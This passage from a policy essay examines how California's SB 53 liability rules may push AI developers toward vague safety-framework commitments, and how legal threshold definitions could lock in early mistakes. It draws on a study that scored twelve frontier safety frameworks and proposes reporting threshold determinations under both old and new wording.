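In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can reduce that risk by promising less. For example, it could write "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause if uplift exceeds 2.8 times", which would make a violation very hard to show.

SB 53's good-faith exception protects a developer that makes a false statement honestly and reasonably, but not one that fails to follow its framework. A developer can therefore publish a precise uplift figure with little legal risk, even if the figure turns out to be wrong, but a precise promise is riskier. A developer that regrets a promise is safest if it revises the framework before making the decision the promise covers, so liability may encourage revisions when they look most suspicious.

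The law firm ZwillGen reads SB 53 as requiring a level of specificity that existing safety documents may lack. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a framework too vague to define its thresholds doesn't comply. But the law requires developers to describe how they "approach" thresholds, and a court might decide that a general description is enough.

Much of the vague wording predates the liability. OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Coggins and colleagues analysed that text and concluded that it did not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk and allowed the chief executive to release even more dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the twelve frameworks, often attached to important actions such as pausing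 development. It remained legally unclear what counts as violating such a framework.

The study scored each framework against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because the criteria came from practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, through an earlier proposal that one of the graders had helped write. The graders assessed what companies had written, not what they did. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%. At least one company had therefore already been more specific on many points, so technical uncertainty can't be the whole reason frameworks are vague.

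SB 53 gives developers a real incentive to be vague, but there is no good evidence so far that this incentive has changed a framework. Anthropic's February 2026 policy turned firm requirements into plans and recommendations. Worry about liability could explain that change, but so could the other reasons Anthropic gave, which are sufficient on their own. Two months later, Anthropic made its threshold for AI research more precise, which a company trying to avoid liability would have had little reason to do. The $1 million penalty is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest the law covers. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

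Researchers could investigate this by applying the December 2025 study's criteria to later versions of the frameworks, since the study gives reasons and quotations for all 780 of its scores. If commitments became less specific at companies that SB 53 covers, but not at companies too small to be covered, liability would be a plausible cause. The evidence would still be weak, because there are only a few companies and the larger ones also tend to be closer to their thresholds.

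### Locking in early mistakes

The main argument against fixing definitions is that the people who write the first ones know less than those who come later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and her co-authors also warn that responding too early can entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

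A legal definition fixed too early can exempt dangerous models from strict safeguards as well as burden harmless ones. Suppose a 2023 law had copied OpenAI's original Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which covered all software. Astra would probably have been below the legal threshold in 2026. OpenAI could have applied strict safeguards anyway, but it could also have pointed out that the law didn't require them.

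California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can't make the changes itself. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but that provision was dropped, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The definition of "catastrophic risk" isn't up for annual review. Its death toll won't become outdated as models improve, but its list of dangerous conduct might, especially the condition that a cyberattack counts only if a model carries it out without human oversight.

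The best answer to the objection is to keep the old definition as a point of comparison instead of a binding rule. A developer could still change a threshold, but for the next three models, say, it would report its determination under both the old and the new wording and act only on the new one. If the old wording was a mistake, the developer would have to add a paragraph to a system card, but not halt a harmless model. Readers would learn whether the new definition changed the result, as they did when researchers applied two definitions of high blood pressure to the same adults. New York's financial regulator, which has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, might be able to require this without a new law.

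Reporting both results has drawbacks. Journalists may quote whichever result sounds more alarming, and a threshold that depends on a saturated test will produce the same result for every new model. The old version must also be clear enough to apply. If neither version defines "significantly help", a developer can report two determinations and still leave readers unsure what changed.
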